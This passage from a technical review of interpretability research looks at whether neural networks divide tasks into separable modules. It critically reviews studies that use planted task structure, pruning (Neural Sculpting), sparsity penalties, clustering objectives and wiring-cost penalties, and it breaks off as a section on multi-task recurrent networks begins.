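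Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) report heavy sharing between tasks in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*. They studied a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards whichever species a one-hot cue specifies. They trained each mask to reproduce the original network's estimates of how much reward each action would bring, which leaves less room for a new solution than training the mask on the task itself. Only about 1.5% of the weights distinguished the tasks, and about 85% of those connected the cue inputs to the first hidden layer.

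The tasks are closely related, so extensive sharing is plausible, but the 1.5% figure is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The procedure removed only about a third of the weights in the underwater network and 13% in a simpler grid-world version, and masks that keep so many weights will overlap whether or not the tasks need the same ones. The underwater network had also learned a mediocre strategy that worked about equally well for every species, so there was little task-specific behaviour to find. The design nearly guarantees the cue's role. When the task is to find a crab, the cue inputs for the other species are zero, so their weights do nothing and the penalty removes them. If the cue connections are excluded from the comparison, only about 0.2% of the weights differ between tasks.

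## Recovering a task structure that is known in advance

Clustering algorithms and learned masks identify candidate modules in any network, even one that has none. Researchers test how often these results are correct by building tasks from known parts. If a method misses those parts, there is little reason to trust the ones it finds in a natural task, where the true parts are unknown.

### What counts as a correct answer

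A researcher can build a known structure into the weights or into the task. The original six-neuron network has two routes because someone chose its weights of 1 and 0.1, so the correct partition is certain. Most studies instead build the structure into the training data and let training set the weights. The known structure is then that of the task, and the trained network may solve the task in some other way. For example, the rewired six-neuron network performs two separable tasks, but each of its hidden neurons contributes to both. A method that sorted those neurons into two groups would match the structure of the tasks but describe the network incorrectly.

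A fair trial should also include a task with no separate parts, to catch methods that find modules everywhere. It should cover many networks, since one success could be luck, and the researchers should fix the method's settings before they look at the answers.

In an early trial, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (*Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, 2018) generated synthetic data with three independent networks. Each network had two hidden layers, 15 neurons per layer and random weights, about two thirds of which they deleted. They ran random inputs through all three networks, then trained one new network on 5,000 examples of the combined inputs and outputs. Training included an L1 penalty (LASSO) on the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero.

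Neurons in the same layer never connect to one another, so they can't form the densely connected groups that most clustering methods look for. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017), an earlier paper by Watanabe and colleagues, makes this point and groups each layer's neurons by how similar their connections to the neighbouring layers are. In the 2018 trial, the three groups in each layer matched the three planted networks. Replacing a group's activations with their averages changed mainly the outputs of the matching network. But Watanabe and colleagues set the algorithm to find three groups per layer, and they showed only one trained network and gave no success rate.

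### Boolean tasks with planted parts

Patil and colleagues ran a much larger trial of their own method, Neural Sculpting. They start from one of their Boolean function graphs, compute its truth table (the correct output for every input), and train a multilayer perceptron on the table. The graph shows in advance which sub-functions are input-separable (have no inputs in common) and which are reused. Reuse here means using one result several times. Applying AND to two different pairs of inputs doesn't count, because a perceptron has to learn the operation again for each pair.

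They first checked whether ordinary training leaves any trace of these properties in the weights. To test separability, they used a function with four inputs and four outputs, in which the first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. Every input neuron still has a path to every output neuron, so they measured how strong the paths are:

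$$\pi(i,j)=\sum_{\text{paths from } i \text{ to } j}\;\prod_{\text{weights on the path}}|w|$$

In the original six-neuron network, this is 1.01 from $x_1$ to $y_1$ and 0.2 from $x_2$ to $y_1$. Rescaling a hidden neuron changes the n-cut but not this value, because the factor α on the incoming weights cancels the factor 1/α on the outgoing weights.

Nine networks, with one to three hidden layers of 24, 36 or 48 neurons, all learned the function perfectly. The paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than the paths between related ones in the networks with one hidden layer, but not in those with two or three.

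This is weaker evidence of mixing than it looks. Each test compares four path strengths with four others, so it could easily miss a real difference. Because the measure ignores signs, it also can't detect when contributions cancel. In the rewired six-neuron network, for example, the path strength from each input to each output is 1, even though $x_2$ has no effect on $y_1$.

The function used to test reuse has four inputs and 16 outputs. Everything the outputs need passes through three gates and then through two, so hidden layers of three and two neurons are enough, and a network of that size did learn the function. In wider networks, the number of neurons in each layer needed to cover 90% of the total path strength was always close to the layer's full width.

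### Removing neurons, then connections

Ordinary training doesn't penalize spare neurons and connections, so Patil and colleagues used pruning. Filan and colleagues had found that pruning makes networks slightly more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Patil and colleagues train the network, delete a small percentage of connections with the smallest weights, and train it again for just as long. They repeat this until accuracy falls below that of the original network. Then they undo the last round, halve the percentage, and continue until they are deleting single connections.

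Pruning connections was enough to expose separable inputs, even in deeper networks. For the reused function, pruning usually reduced the second hidden layer to the two neurons it needs but left more than three in the first layer. The suspected cause is that early rounds of pruning remove some connections from every neuron, leaving none with the dense connections that the three shared gates require.

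Their solution is to remove whole neurons first. They give each hidden neuron *i* a score

$$S_i=\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i}\,a_i\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's error and $a_i$ is the neuron's activation. The score estimates how much the error would change if the neuron were silent. They delete the lowest-scoring neurons and retrain, with the same halving procedure, until each layer is as narrow as it can be. Only then do they prune connections. Networks pruned in this order passed both structural tests.

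The result depends on how many neurons and connections are removed in each round. The researchers tried 14 step sizes for neurons and five for connections on every network, and kept the sparsest result. This is a fair way to choose because it doesn't use the known task structure.

### From a sparse network to modules

Neural Sculpting describes each neuron in a pruned network by a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each neuron in later layers that it can reach. Neurons that work on the same sub-function should reach the same later neurons, so the method groups neurons with similar lists. This only works after pruning has removed many of the paths, since in an unpruned network every neuron reaches every neuron in later layers.

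The method starts with each neuron of a layer in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. It measures the distance between two lists as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. To choose the number of groups *k*, it scores each division:

$$M=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(A_{ii}-\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k}A_{ij}\Big]^2\right)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the total distance between the neurons of group *i* and those of group *j*, scaled so that all the distances in the layer add up to 1. The formula has the same form as *Q* but uses distances in place of connection weights, so lower values are better.

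Suppose a layer has four neurons. The first two each reach $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the other two each reach $y_3$ and $y_4$, so the distance is 0 within each pair and 1 between the pairs. Dividing the layer into the two pairs gives *M* = −0.5. Also splitting one pair into single neurons gives −0.375, and forming two groups with one neuron from each pair gives 0.

The score doesn't show whether a layer contains one group, or as many groups as neurons. In doubtful cases, the method counts the later neurons that two groups both reach, and separates the groups if the count is lower than expected by chance. In the example, the expected count is 2 × 2/4 = 1, but the two pairs share no later neurons, so they stay separate.

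The last step joins groups across layers. If $e_{ij}$ is the number of connections from group *i* in one layer to group *j* in the next, the two merge when

$$\frac{e_{ij}}{\sum_{j'}e_{ij'}}\ge\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}e_{i'j}}\ge\delta$$

With δ = 0.9, the value used for Boolean functions, at least 90% of the first group's outgoing connections must lead to the second group, and at least 90% of the second group's incoming connections must come from the first. A reused group sends its connections to several places, so it fails the first condition and remains a separate module.

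### How often Neural Sculpting finds the planted parts

Patil and colleagues tested the whole procedure on four functions. One has separable inputs, one has a reused sub-function, and one has both. The fourth has no separate parts, so the procedure should find a single module. They ran 36 trials per function, one for each combination of three network widths, three depths and four random seeds. The success rate was high when the network was deeper than the function's graph.

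These rates are probably optimistic, because the same four functions were also used to choose the method's settings. Those settings mattered, since using *M* to pick the number of groups gave the right structure 99% of the time, compared with 49% for two standard alternatives.

The results also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment. The separable inputs were recovered correctly at every learning rate at which the networks learned the task, but the reused sub-function was recovered less reliably. In networks with two hidden layers of 24 neurons, its success rate was between 0 and 25% at a learning rate of 0.01, and between 50 and 100% at 0.1, depending on how many examples went into each adjustment. Lower learning rates tended to leave too many connections in place. An analyst who doesn't know the task structure in advance could therefore still choose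 the learning rate that gives the sparsest network.

In further experiments with new functions, the method found a shared sub-function less often when fewer outputs used it. This is probably because a network saves few connections by building a shared part that few outputs use.

Overlapping inputs caused a different problem. Two sub-functions with four inputs each were easy to tell apart when they shared no inputs, and harder as they shared more. With three or four shared inputs, the early hidden neurons often ended up in one module, though in deeper networks the method could still separate the two sub-functions near the outputs. Patil and colleagues suggest that removing too many neurons may push the network to compute intermediate results that both sub-functions can use. If so, removing neurons to reveal reused parts can also merge parts that are separate in the task.

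The modules that can be found depend on the network's depth. One function, for example, has five levels, counting inputs and outputs. Two separable sub-functions feed a middle one, which feeds two output sub-functions. All of these parts could be recovered from networks with at least five layers, but in shallower ones the middle and output parts merged into a single module. This merging isn't necessarily an error, since a shallower network has to compute the function in fewer levels, and the parts may not be separate in any graph with that few levels.

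In many of the failed trials, the method recovered a different graph that computes the same function but has two to six extra connections. Patil and colleagues usually counted these results as failures to recover the overall structure. The method may therefore have described the networks more accurately than its success rates suggest. A few networks had structures that matched none of the valid graphs.

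### Two handwritten digits at once

The next test was closer to a natural task. Patil and colleagues gave a network two MNIST digits side by side and 20 outputs, ten for each digit. They trained 36 networks with two to four hidden layers and pruned them as long as accuracy stayed at 99% or more. In 33 of them, the method found two completely separate modules, one for each digit.

This shows that the procedure can handle real images and networks with up to 1,568 neurons per layer. But the case is easy because the digits have separate inputs and outputs, and the researchers paired them evenly, so one digit gives no information about the other. Any connection between the two halves is useless, and pruning should eventually delete it.

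In a harder version, the network still receives two digits from 0 to 7 as separate images, but its outputs are three Boolean functions that combine the digits' binary codes. An engineer would recognise each digit separately and then combine the bits. The method found the three output modules in most networks, and it found the two input modules when the networks were deep enough. In the middle layers, however, it seldom assigned neurons to either the input or the output modules, and often put them all in one module.

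Patil and colleagues suspect that even their deepest networks were too shallow for the function, although all of them reached 98% accuracy. The networks may also have combined the two images before they finished processing either digit, in which case a single middle module would be correct. The experiment can't show whether the method failed or the networks didn't use the planted structure.

### Five arithmetic rules in one network

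Shi and colleagues encourage sparsity during training instead of pruning afterwards. Their network applies five arithmetic rules (a sum, a product, two squares and the composite *a*(*a* + *b*)) to two seven-bit numbers and keeps the last seven bits of each result. It has three hidden layers of 300 neurons. Training minimises the error plus an L1 penalty, which is the average absolute weight in each layer, summed over the layers and multiplied by a strength *l*. They trained 30 networks in each condition.

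To find the weights that matter for rule *r*, they silenced every weight *q* on its own and measured how far the rule's outputs moved:

$$S_{r,q}=\mathbb{E}_x\left\|f_r(x)-f_r^{(-q)}(x)\right\|^2$$

Here $f_r(x)$ is the network's answer for rule *r*, and $f_r^{(-q)}(x)$ is its answer without weight *q*. The network has 194,700 weights. For each rule, they kept the highest-scoring quarter of each layer's weights, except any whose effect was practically zero, and silenced all the others together. They left the neurons' biases in place.

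The resulting subnetworks kept much of their accuracy on their own rule and lost more on the others. Subnetworks that combined the weights for several rules likewise kept much of their accuracy on those rules and lost more on the rest. The same pattern appeared when the five rules were logical operations on bits, and when the numbers were presented as pairs of MNIST images.

The penalty made the subnetworks smaller and more accurate. Without it, the best quarter of the weights could not fully reproduce the network's performance on a rule. At strength 1, subnetworks with about as many weights were much more accurate. At strength 5, the subnetworks were far smaller and nearly as accurate as the full network. The smallest subnetworks for *a*(*a* + *b*) kept about 1% of the weights. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, gave larger and less accurate subnetworks.

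Accuracy here is the share of individual bits that are correct, which makes the differences between rules hard to judge. A network that output zero for every bit would get 50% of the bits right for *a* + *b*, 57% for *ab* and 69% for *a*². So even a subnetwork that could no longer compute a rule could score well above half of the full network's accuracy.

In a related experiment, Shi and colleagues gave one rule five times its usual weight in training. When they favoured *ab* or *a*(*a* + *b*), the subnetworks' relative accuracy on their own rule was about 0.16 to 0.19 higher than their average on the other four. The margin was much smaller when they favoured a square. If the full network got everything right, a subnetwork that was perfect on its own rule and output zeros for the other four would have a margin of about 0.4.

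They also used a score that doesn't depend on accuracy. Let $p_{r,q}$ be the share of weight *q*'s importance that belongs to rule *r*, after adjusting for the size of each rule's outputs and counting only the rules whose subnetwork includes the weight. The weight's specialisation among the five rules is

$$z_q=\frac{\sum_r p_{r,q}^2-\tfrac15}{1-\tfrac15}$$

A weight that matters for only one rule scores 1, one that matters equally for two scores 0.375, and one that matters equally for all five scores 0. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with more important weights counting for more.

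Without the penalty, the median scores at the end of training were 0.28 for the first hidden layer's weights, 0.38 for the second's and 0.28 for the third's. At strength 5 (which here corresponds to a training coefficient of 1), the third layer became more specialised during training, and its score rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.88 after 5,000. The second layer reached intermediate values, and the first stayed only weakly specialised. The scores rely on estimates of each weight's effect from the slope of the outputs, which is much faster than silencing the weights one by one.

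It makes sense that the first layer is shared, since all five rules start from the same two numbers. Shi and colleagues also argue mathematically that an L1 penalty can isolate each task's weights when the signals those weights carry are distinct enough, but does so less reliably when the signals are strongly correlated. They suggest that later layers make the signals easier to separate. Their proof covers a linear approximation to the network, so it gives a possible explanation but doesn't show that training works this way.

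They repeated the extraction in 23 small transformers, each with two attention blocks and 32-dimensional activations. The subnetworks again kept their own rule and did worse on the others, though how much worse depended on the rule. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to perceptrons, but transformers this small provide little evidence about language models.

All these tests lack two controls. Shi and colleagues used the same held-out examples to choose the weights and to measure the subnetworks' accuracy. They also tested each subnetwork by itself, but not the network without it. Lepori and colleagues found that testing the network without the subnetwork gives more reliable evidence.

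### Recombining the parts

Shi and colleagues then rebuilt *a*(*a* + *b*) from the other subnetworks without further training, once for each of its two decompositions. In the first, the multiplication subnetwork receives *a* and the addition subnetwork's result. In the second, the addition subnetwork receives *a*² and *ab* from the subnetworks for those rules. Each subnetwork runs as its own masked copy of the network, and the researchers rounded the results to zeros and ones before passing them on.

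Both versions worked at all four penalty strengths in the comparison, including zero. At strengths 5 and 10, they were at least as accurate as the full network in computing *a*(*a* + *b*). The first version was slightly more accurate throughout.

This experiment is a good test of whether a subnetwork computes its rule on inputs that another subnetwork produces, but it is weaker evidence of modularity. The full network can already add and multiply, so someone could pass its sum back in and read off the product without extracting any subnetworks. The researchers also supplied the connections between the subnetworks, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained network computes *a*(*a* + *b*) by reusing its own addition or multiplication.

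### Revealing structure or creating it

Neural Sculpting changes the network it analyses. It retrains the remaining weights after every deletion, so the pruned network may do the task differently from the original. In the rewired six-neuron network, all eight connections matter. But if we delete some and retrain, the sparsest network that still performs both tasks has four connections, which form two separate routes. The method would then find two modules, which is correct for the tasks and the pruned network but wrong for the original network.

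This doesn't undermine Patil and colleagues' stated aim of uncovering the task's structure, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to inspect a network already in use. One check would be to silence each recovered module's neurons in the original network and look for a double dissociation. Finding one would be strong evidence that the division existed before pruning, but its absence would be harder to interpret, because the original network still has the neurons that pruning removed, and these might compensate for the damage.

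Shi and colleagues don't retrain when they extract a subnetwork, so their extraction is closer to recovery in the strict sense. But the penalty acts throughout training and helps create the network they analyse. Their comparison shows that the penalty leads to more specialised weights, but not that networks trained without it contain equally separate parts that are harder to see.

Part of the increase may also come from better measurement. Silencing one weight at a time underestimates the importance of weights that duplicate each other. An L1 penalty tends to remove such duplicates, making single-weight scores more reliable. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can miss redundant pathways.

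### Separate outputs and late specialisation

Each of the five rules has its own seven output neurons, which could explain much of the specialisation in the third hidden layer. If the penalty leaves a neuron in that layer connected only to the *a* + *b* outputs, every weight leading into it matters only for *a* + *b* and so gets a score of 1. The output weights can therefore affect the specialisation score even though it leaves them out.

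The score of 0.88 could therefore partly measure specialisation by output neuron instead of by rule. The result is still informative, because a neuron could have kept connections to several rules' outputs, and related rules such as *a*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) might have shared more neurons than they did. A simple control would divide the 35 output neurons into five arbitrary groups of seven that mix the rules, and compute the same score for those groups. If that score were nearly as high, the rules would explain little of the original result. A more demanding control would give all the rules the same outputs and a task cue, as Csordás and colleagues did for addition and multiplication, where they found no clear double dissociation.

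The digit experiments of Patil and colleagues raise the same concern. Their method did well near the separate images and outputs, but poorly in between. Their experiments with Boolean functions are better evidence that the method can recover internal structure, because in deep enough networks it found a shared middle part that was neither an input nor an output module.

### From planted tasks to natural ones

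The truth table of a planted task contains every possible input, so pruning can't delete anything the function needs without lowering accuracy. With natural data, a sub-function might matter in only one example in 10,000, and pruning that stops at 99% accuracy could remove it entirely without the analyst learning that it existed.

The thresholds may not carry over to new tasks either. When Patil and colleagues moved from Boolean functions to digits, they lowered the merging threshold δ from 0.9 to 0.6 and made the threshold on *M* stricter, from −0.2 to −0.3. They could check whether the new values gave sensible modules because they had planted the task structure. An analyst studying a natural task could report how the modules change as the thresholds vary, but couldn't tell which set of modules was right.

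Shi and colleagues defined the rules, the combined rule and the outputs themselves, which they list as a more basic limit of their study. Their method can't score any weights without a separate output for each task. Neural Sculpting can be used without knowing the tasks, but it has to retrain the network after every round of pruning, for each of the 70 combinations of step sizes. This is practical for a small perceptron but would take far too much compute for a large language model.

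## Whether separate wiring produces separate functions

Training normally shapes a network's wiring and its functions together, so it's hard to tell whether separate wiring leads to separate functions. Some researchers therefore control the wiring themselves. They divide a network into communities, or penalise connections so that communities form, then train it and measure what each community does. If the communities perform different functions, partitioning a network's graph is a reasonable way to look for the parts that handle different tasks.

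### Two modules and a controlled number of connections

Béna and Goodman ran the most thorough experiment of this kind. The network in their 2025 paper has two recurrent modules of *n* neurons each. Every neuron connects to all the others in its own module, and a fraction *p* of the $n^2$ possible connections runs from each module to the other. The modularity score then depends only on *p*:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

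It is 0 when every neuron connects to every other, and approaches 0.5, the maximum for two modules of equal size, as the connections between the modules disappear.

In the main design, each module receives one handwritten digit. The network must output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. The answer depends on both digits, but the modules can divide the work, with each recognising its own digit and passing on a single bit that encodes whether it is odd or even.

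Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- *Probing*: they froze the trained network and trained a new classifier to identify one of the digits from one module's activations.
- *Ablation*: they trained one classifier to identify the digits from both modules' activations, then silenced a module and measured the loss of accuracy.
- *Correlation*: they compared a module's activations on pairs of inputs that share one digit, to see which digit its activity follows.

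Each measure gives a value $M(m,k)$ for module *m* and digit *k*. They rescale it so that chance, *b*, becomes 0 and the maximum stays at 1, and then combine the values:

$$\bar M=\frac{M-b}{1-b},\qquad F^m=\bar M(m,0)-\bar M(m,1),\qquad F=\frac{|F^0-F^1|}{2}$$

Suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 60% of the time, with chance at 10%. The rescaled values are 0.94 and 0.56, so if both modules behave this way, *F* is 0.39.

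With 25 neurons per module, specialisation was weak on all three measures even when *Q* was above 0.4, and rose steeply only as *Q* came near its maximum. Béna and Goodman's 2021 experiments, which used 100 neurons per module, gave more precise thresholds. Specialisation measured by probing and correlation did not rise until *Q* passed 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between modules are present. A measure based on learned masks rose earlier, but not substantially until *Q* was about 0.4, or *p* about 0.11. Béna and Goodman conclude that a network with a *Q* of 0.35 may have little or no specialisation, although it would count as clearly modular by the rule of thumb that a *Q* of 0.3 to 0.7 indicates a strong partition.

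### Why a high score was not enough

*Q* counts connections, but function depends on how much information can cross between modules. In a network with 25 neurons per module, a *Q* of 0.4 still leaves about 69 connections in each direction. Four connections that were each either on or off could transmit any of the ten digits, since they have 16 combinations. The training did not penalise a module for sending more than the one bit the task requires.

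The score also depends on the size of the modules. With a hundred connections in each direction between modules, *Q* is 0.36 when each module has 25 neurons and 0.49 when each has 100. The larger network looks much more modular, although it has the same number of connections between its modules.

The low specialisation scores may overstate how much the modules' functions overlap, because a probe detects information that a module holds whether or not the network uses it. In the 2021 experiments, a retrained readout could identify the digits very well even when the recurrent weights were random, so Béna and Goodman passed each module's output through a bottleneck of five neurons before probing it. Their ablation measure has a similar weakness, because it measures the loss of accuracy in a new classifier rather than in the network's own output. A module might therefore hold information about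 the other digit but barely use it. That would still violate Fodor's condition that a module has limited access to outside information, but the functions would be less mixed than if both modules fully processed both digits.

Béna and Goodman also point out that their task needs only one bit to cross between modules, which could explain why specialisation appeared only at extreme sparsity. The exact sparsity thresholds may not apply to other tasks.

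### Separable inputs and scarce resources

Béna and Goodman next varied the data, the resources and the architecture. They changed how often the two digits were the same, and so how informative each digit was about the other. When the digits were strongly related, the modules didn't specialise. The modules specialised more when they received letters from two separate sets instead of digits from the same set. Learning to recognise one set of letters helps less with the other, so there is less to gain from a module that can do both.

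The layout of the inputs strongly affected specialisation. When each module received only its own image, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between the modules, the only route for information about the other digit. When both modules received both images, specialisation was much lower and depended mainly on module size. It appeared when the modules became too small for either to recognise both digits by itself.

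This may be compatible with the finding of Csordás and colleagues that small networks share more weights between tasks, because scarcity can remove duplicated work in both cases. Two copies of an adder merge into one when there is no room for both, and two modules that each recognise both digits come to recognise one digit each.

Specialisation was also higher when both modules fed a common output layer than when each had its own and the more confident one gave the answer. With separate output layers, one module often produced all the answers while the other supplied information. The answering module needed information about both digits, so *F* was low. As Béna and Goodman acknowledge, this is arguably still a division of labour, but their measures weren't designed to detect it.

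### Specialisation over time

Specialisation can also change while a recurrent network processes a single input. Béna and Goodman measured it at every time step in networks with separate inputs and a common output. With an unchanging image and many connections, specialisation fell as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed at that lower level. All the information was available from the start, so further exchange probably added little. When Béna and Goodman added noise that changed at every step, specialisation kept falling, since each step brought new information that was useful to share.

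In another version, the digits appeared at random times. When only one digit had appeared, both modules came to represent it, even the one that normally handled the other digit. Once both had appeared, each module first specialised in its own digit, and then the specialisation faded. Measuring the same network at different moments could therefore support opposite conclusions. Analysts of recurrent networks should state when in a trial they measured or lesioned the network, as well as where.

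### Training a network to form clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested much larger networks by making clusters part of the training goal. They assign the input and output neurons of a weight matrix to *k* clusters and define clusterability as the share of squared weight that stays within a cluster:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{1}[i,j\text{ in the same cluster}]}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}-\lambda C$$

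Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training error, and λ sets how strongly training rewards clusterability. They found that the initial choice of clusters made no lasting difference, so they mostly used four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons.

Without this term, the networks were barely clustered. The best two-way division of an image network had a *C* of about 0.6, when a random division would give 0.5. Adding the term made the clusters nearly separate. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, *C* for four clusters rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes through the training data. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113) perfectly, with every component fully clustered. Its number representations closely resembled those in earlier work on ordinary networks, which suggests it learned the same algorithm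 despite its different wiring.

Silencing one cluster at a time showed whether it was necessary for a function, and silencing all the others showed whether it was sufficient. In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, some clusters specialised, including one that was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But clusters in a network trained without the clustering term also specialised in classes, so the truck cluster alone doesn't show that clustering creates specialised modules.

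Gemma, a larger language model, showed hardly any specialisation by type of chemistry question, whether or not it was trained to be clustered, and the clustered version performed worse. The results for GPT-2, another language model, are hard to interpret because the paper describes them in two conflicting ways. According to the main text, most examples could be solved by only one or two clusters of the modular model, which suggests specialisation. An appendix interprets the same results as showing that three clusters could often each solve an example alone, which suggests the opposite.

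Clustering made circuits smaller. For each image class, Golechha and colleagues removed connections that didn't contribute and counted the parameters that remained. On CIFAR-10, these circuits were on average 61.25% larger in the unclustered network, and results for handwritten digits were similar. They argue that the connections removed by clustering don't alone explain the difference, since they count only 1,024 connections between clusters among 271,424 parameters. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs divided into four equal clusters actually has 3,072 such connections, but that is only about 1% of the total. Smaller circuits should be easier to study. The pruning method was slow, which limited this test to small networks.

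One likely reason for the lack of extra specialisation is that a clustered layer can process inputs that an earlier layer has already mixed. In the rewired six-neuron network, both tasks need both hidden neurons. An added layer that copies $h_1$ to $g_1$ and $h_2$ to $g_2$ would have a *C* of 1, but silencing either $g_1$ or $g_2$ would still spoil both tasks. To prevent this, the clusters would have to match from one layer to the next, an extension that Golechha and colleagues describe. They also suggest that their clusters may have been the wrong size for the tasks.

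Squaring the weights can also make the separation look more complete than it is. With four equal clusters, there are three times as many possible connections between clusters as within them. If *C* is 0.97 and the weights in each of these two groups are about equal in magnitude, a connection between clusters is about a tenth as strong as one within a cluster, and the connections between clusters make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight.

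Even a module with a clear effect may not do the job its designer expected. *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a network in which a 36-neuron controller connects to two action modules, both directly and through two intermediate modules. The intermediate modules diverted some of the controller's output, which regulated how strongly it drove the action modules. They didn't carry the policy, the rule that selects actions, since performance fell to about the level of random play when the researchers cut the direct connections.

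### Making long connections expensive

A different approach gives every neuron a position and penalizes long connections, without grouping the neurons in advance. It grew out of research on evolution. Kashtan and Alon (2005) found that modular networks evolved when the goal kept changing but each new goal reused the same sub-goals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that penalizing connections could also produce modular networks, even when the goal didn't change.

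Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, applied such a cost to recurrent networks with 131 hidden neurons at fixed, random positions on a circle. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=E+\eta\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}|w_{ij}|$$

where *E* is the error, $D_{ij}$ is the distance between two neurons, and η is the strength of the cost. Fewer than 10% of the possible connections exist at any time. During training, the algorithm repeatedly removes some connections and adds the same number elsewhere, with short ones more likely.

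A moderate penalty raised *Q* and often improved accuracy, but a very high penalty lowered both. The test of function used GRUs, which are networks with gates that control what they remember, trained to recognise seven kinds of human activity from body-sensor data. The seven activities were the sub-tasks, so this tests specialisation within one classification task, not between separately trained tasks.

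In an example network trained with the wiring cost, the Louvain algorithm found four communities. Zhang and colleagues removed each one and measured the change in accuracy for every activity. They then calculated task variance, which is high when removing a community affects some activities much more than others, and module variance, which is high when an activity depends on some communities much more than others. Both were significantly higher on average in networks trained with this cost, for all three rewiring algorithms.

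This is evidence that the communities matter for different activities, but it isn't a double dissociation. Both variances would be above zero even if removing one community ruined only the recognition of walking and no other removal had any effect. In the example network, removing any of three communities nearly eliminated recognition of several of the same activities, which looks more like shared dependence on all three than separate functions. Falling might have been an exception, but the paper's results for it are inconsistent. Falling is listed among the activities that those lesions damaged, yet the paper also reports that removing two of the same communities did not impair its recognition.

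Lesion size also confounds the comparison. Networks trained without the cost split into more communities, which must be smaller on average. Smaller lesions limit how high either variance can be, so the comparison needs size-matched random groups like those Hod and colleagues used.

### A control policy with one module per axis

The clearest positive result comes from Soligo and colleagues, who trained networks to move an agent through small grids. In one environment, the agent must reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. A second environment adds a dimension to this task, and in a third the agent must go to the correct one of two keys. The networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They take the positions of objects relative to the agent as input and output a direction of movement.

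The penalty on each connection depends on its length $d_{ij}$ as well as its weight:

$$L_{cc}=\lambda_{cc}\sum_{i,j}\log\big((d_{ij}-d_s)|w_{ij}|+1\big)$$

The constant $d_s$ sets how much length matters relative to weight. Because of the logarithm, one connection of weight 2 is penalised less than two connections of weight 1 with the same length, so the penalty favours a few strong connections. The algorithm also periodically swaps the positions of the most strongly connected neurons in each layer with others in that layer if this lowers the penalty. The length penalty and the swapping worked better together than either did alone.

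As the penalty grew, separate modules appeared first in the later layers, while the first layer still shared inputs. The positions of objects along one axis ended up next to the actions for moving along that axis. With a strong penalty, the modules in the two obstacle tasks became completely independent. In the key task, both modules still used the input that identifies the correct key, which both need.

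Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by replacing all its parameters with −50. In one key-task network, disabling a module reduced up and down movements by 95%. In a three-dimensional network, disabling one reduced forward and backward movements by 83%. With a weaker penalty in the key task, disabling one module reduced up and down movements by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right movements by only 42%.

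Part of this effect may be an artefact of how the researchers disabled the modules. If a module includes the output neurons for up and down, setting their parameters to −50 could suppress those actions whatever the hidden neurons do. The agent's remaining behaviour is better evidence of separate functions. In the obstacle tasks, it succeeded less often, but the proportion of its actions that led to failure didn't rise, so it could evidently still make sensible decisions with its other modules. When the researchers reversed the signs of a module's parameters instead, the agent moved the wrong way, and its average return in the three-dimensional task fell by 73%, compared with 36% when they disabled a module.

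The same method produced only one module for the video game Pong, which Soligo and colleagues attribute to the game's simple navigation. This shows that the penalty doesn't always create several modules. Separation also lowered average returns, by about 12% in the obstacle tasks but only 0.8% in the key task at the point where modules emerged.

### Why some separations worked

The grid tasks are easy to divide by axis, because horizontal position matters mostly for horizontal movement and each axis has its own inputs and outputs. Béna and Goodman likewise found more specialisation when each module had its own image. In the networks of Golechha and colleagues, by contrast, different classes or kinds of question entered through the same inputs, and the arbitrary clusters did not match any natural division of the task.

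The networks also differed in capacity. The grid networks had lost roughly 90% or more of their parameters by the time modules emerged, which left little room for duplicate functions. The clustering term in Golechha and colleagues' networks restricted where strong weights could go but left most of the image network's parameters untouched, and each cluster could still contribute to many classes.

The strength of the constraint matters in every layer where information can mix. Soligo and colleagues penalised connections throughout the network, and a strong enough penalty separated the obstacle-task modules from input to output. Separating one matrix almost perfectly is a much weaker constraint if neighbouring layers can recombine the signals.

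The measures also differ in how strict they are. In the key task, the identity of the correct key could probably be decoded with a probe from both modules, so probing might indicate overlap even where the behavioural effects of lesions show a division by axis. High variance after lesions is easier to achieve than a double dissociation or strict separation of information.

These experiments suggest that communities in ordinary trained networks are weak evidence of separate functions. In Béna and Goodman's 2021 networks, two of the three measures began to rise only when about 1% of a module's connections led out of it. In the most clearly clustered digit classifiers of Filan and colleagues, the corresponding share of connection weight was about 70%. The two figures come from different designs and measure different quantities, but the gap is too large to assume that a better-than-chance partition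 shows how a network divides its tasks.

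## Recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks

Neuroscientists have also looked for modules in networks that were not divided into modules beforehand. They train one recurrent network on many overlapping tasks, without rewarding modularity, and search its activity for groups of neurons with similar roles. The standard set of tasks comes from Yang and colleagues (2019). Driscoll and colleagues later used a simplified version to work out what the groups compute.

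### Twenty tasks for one network

At every time step, the network updates its hidden activations:

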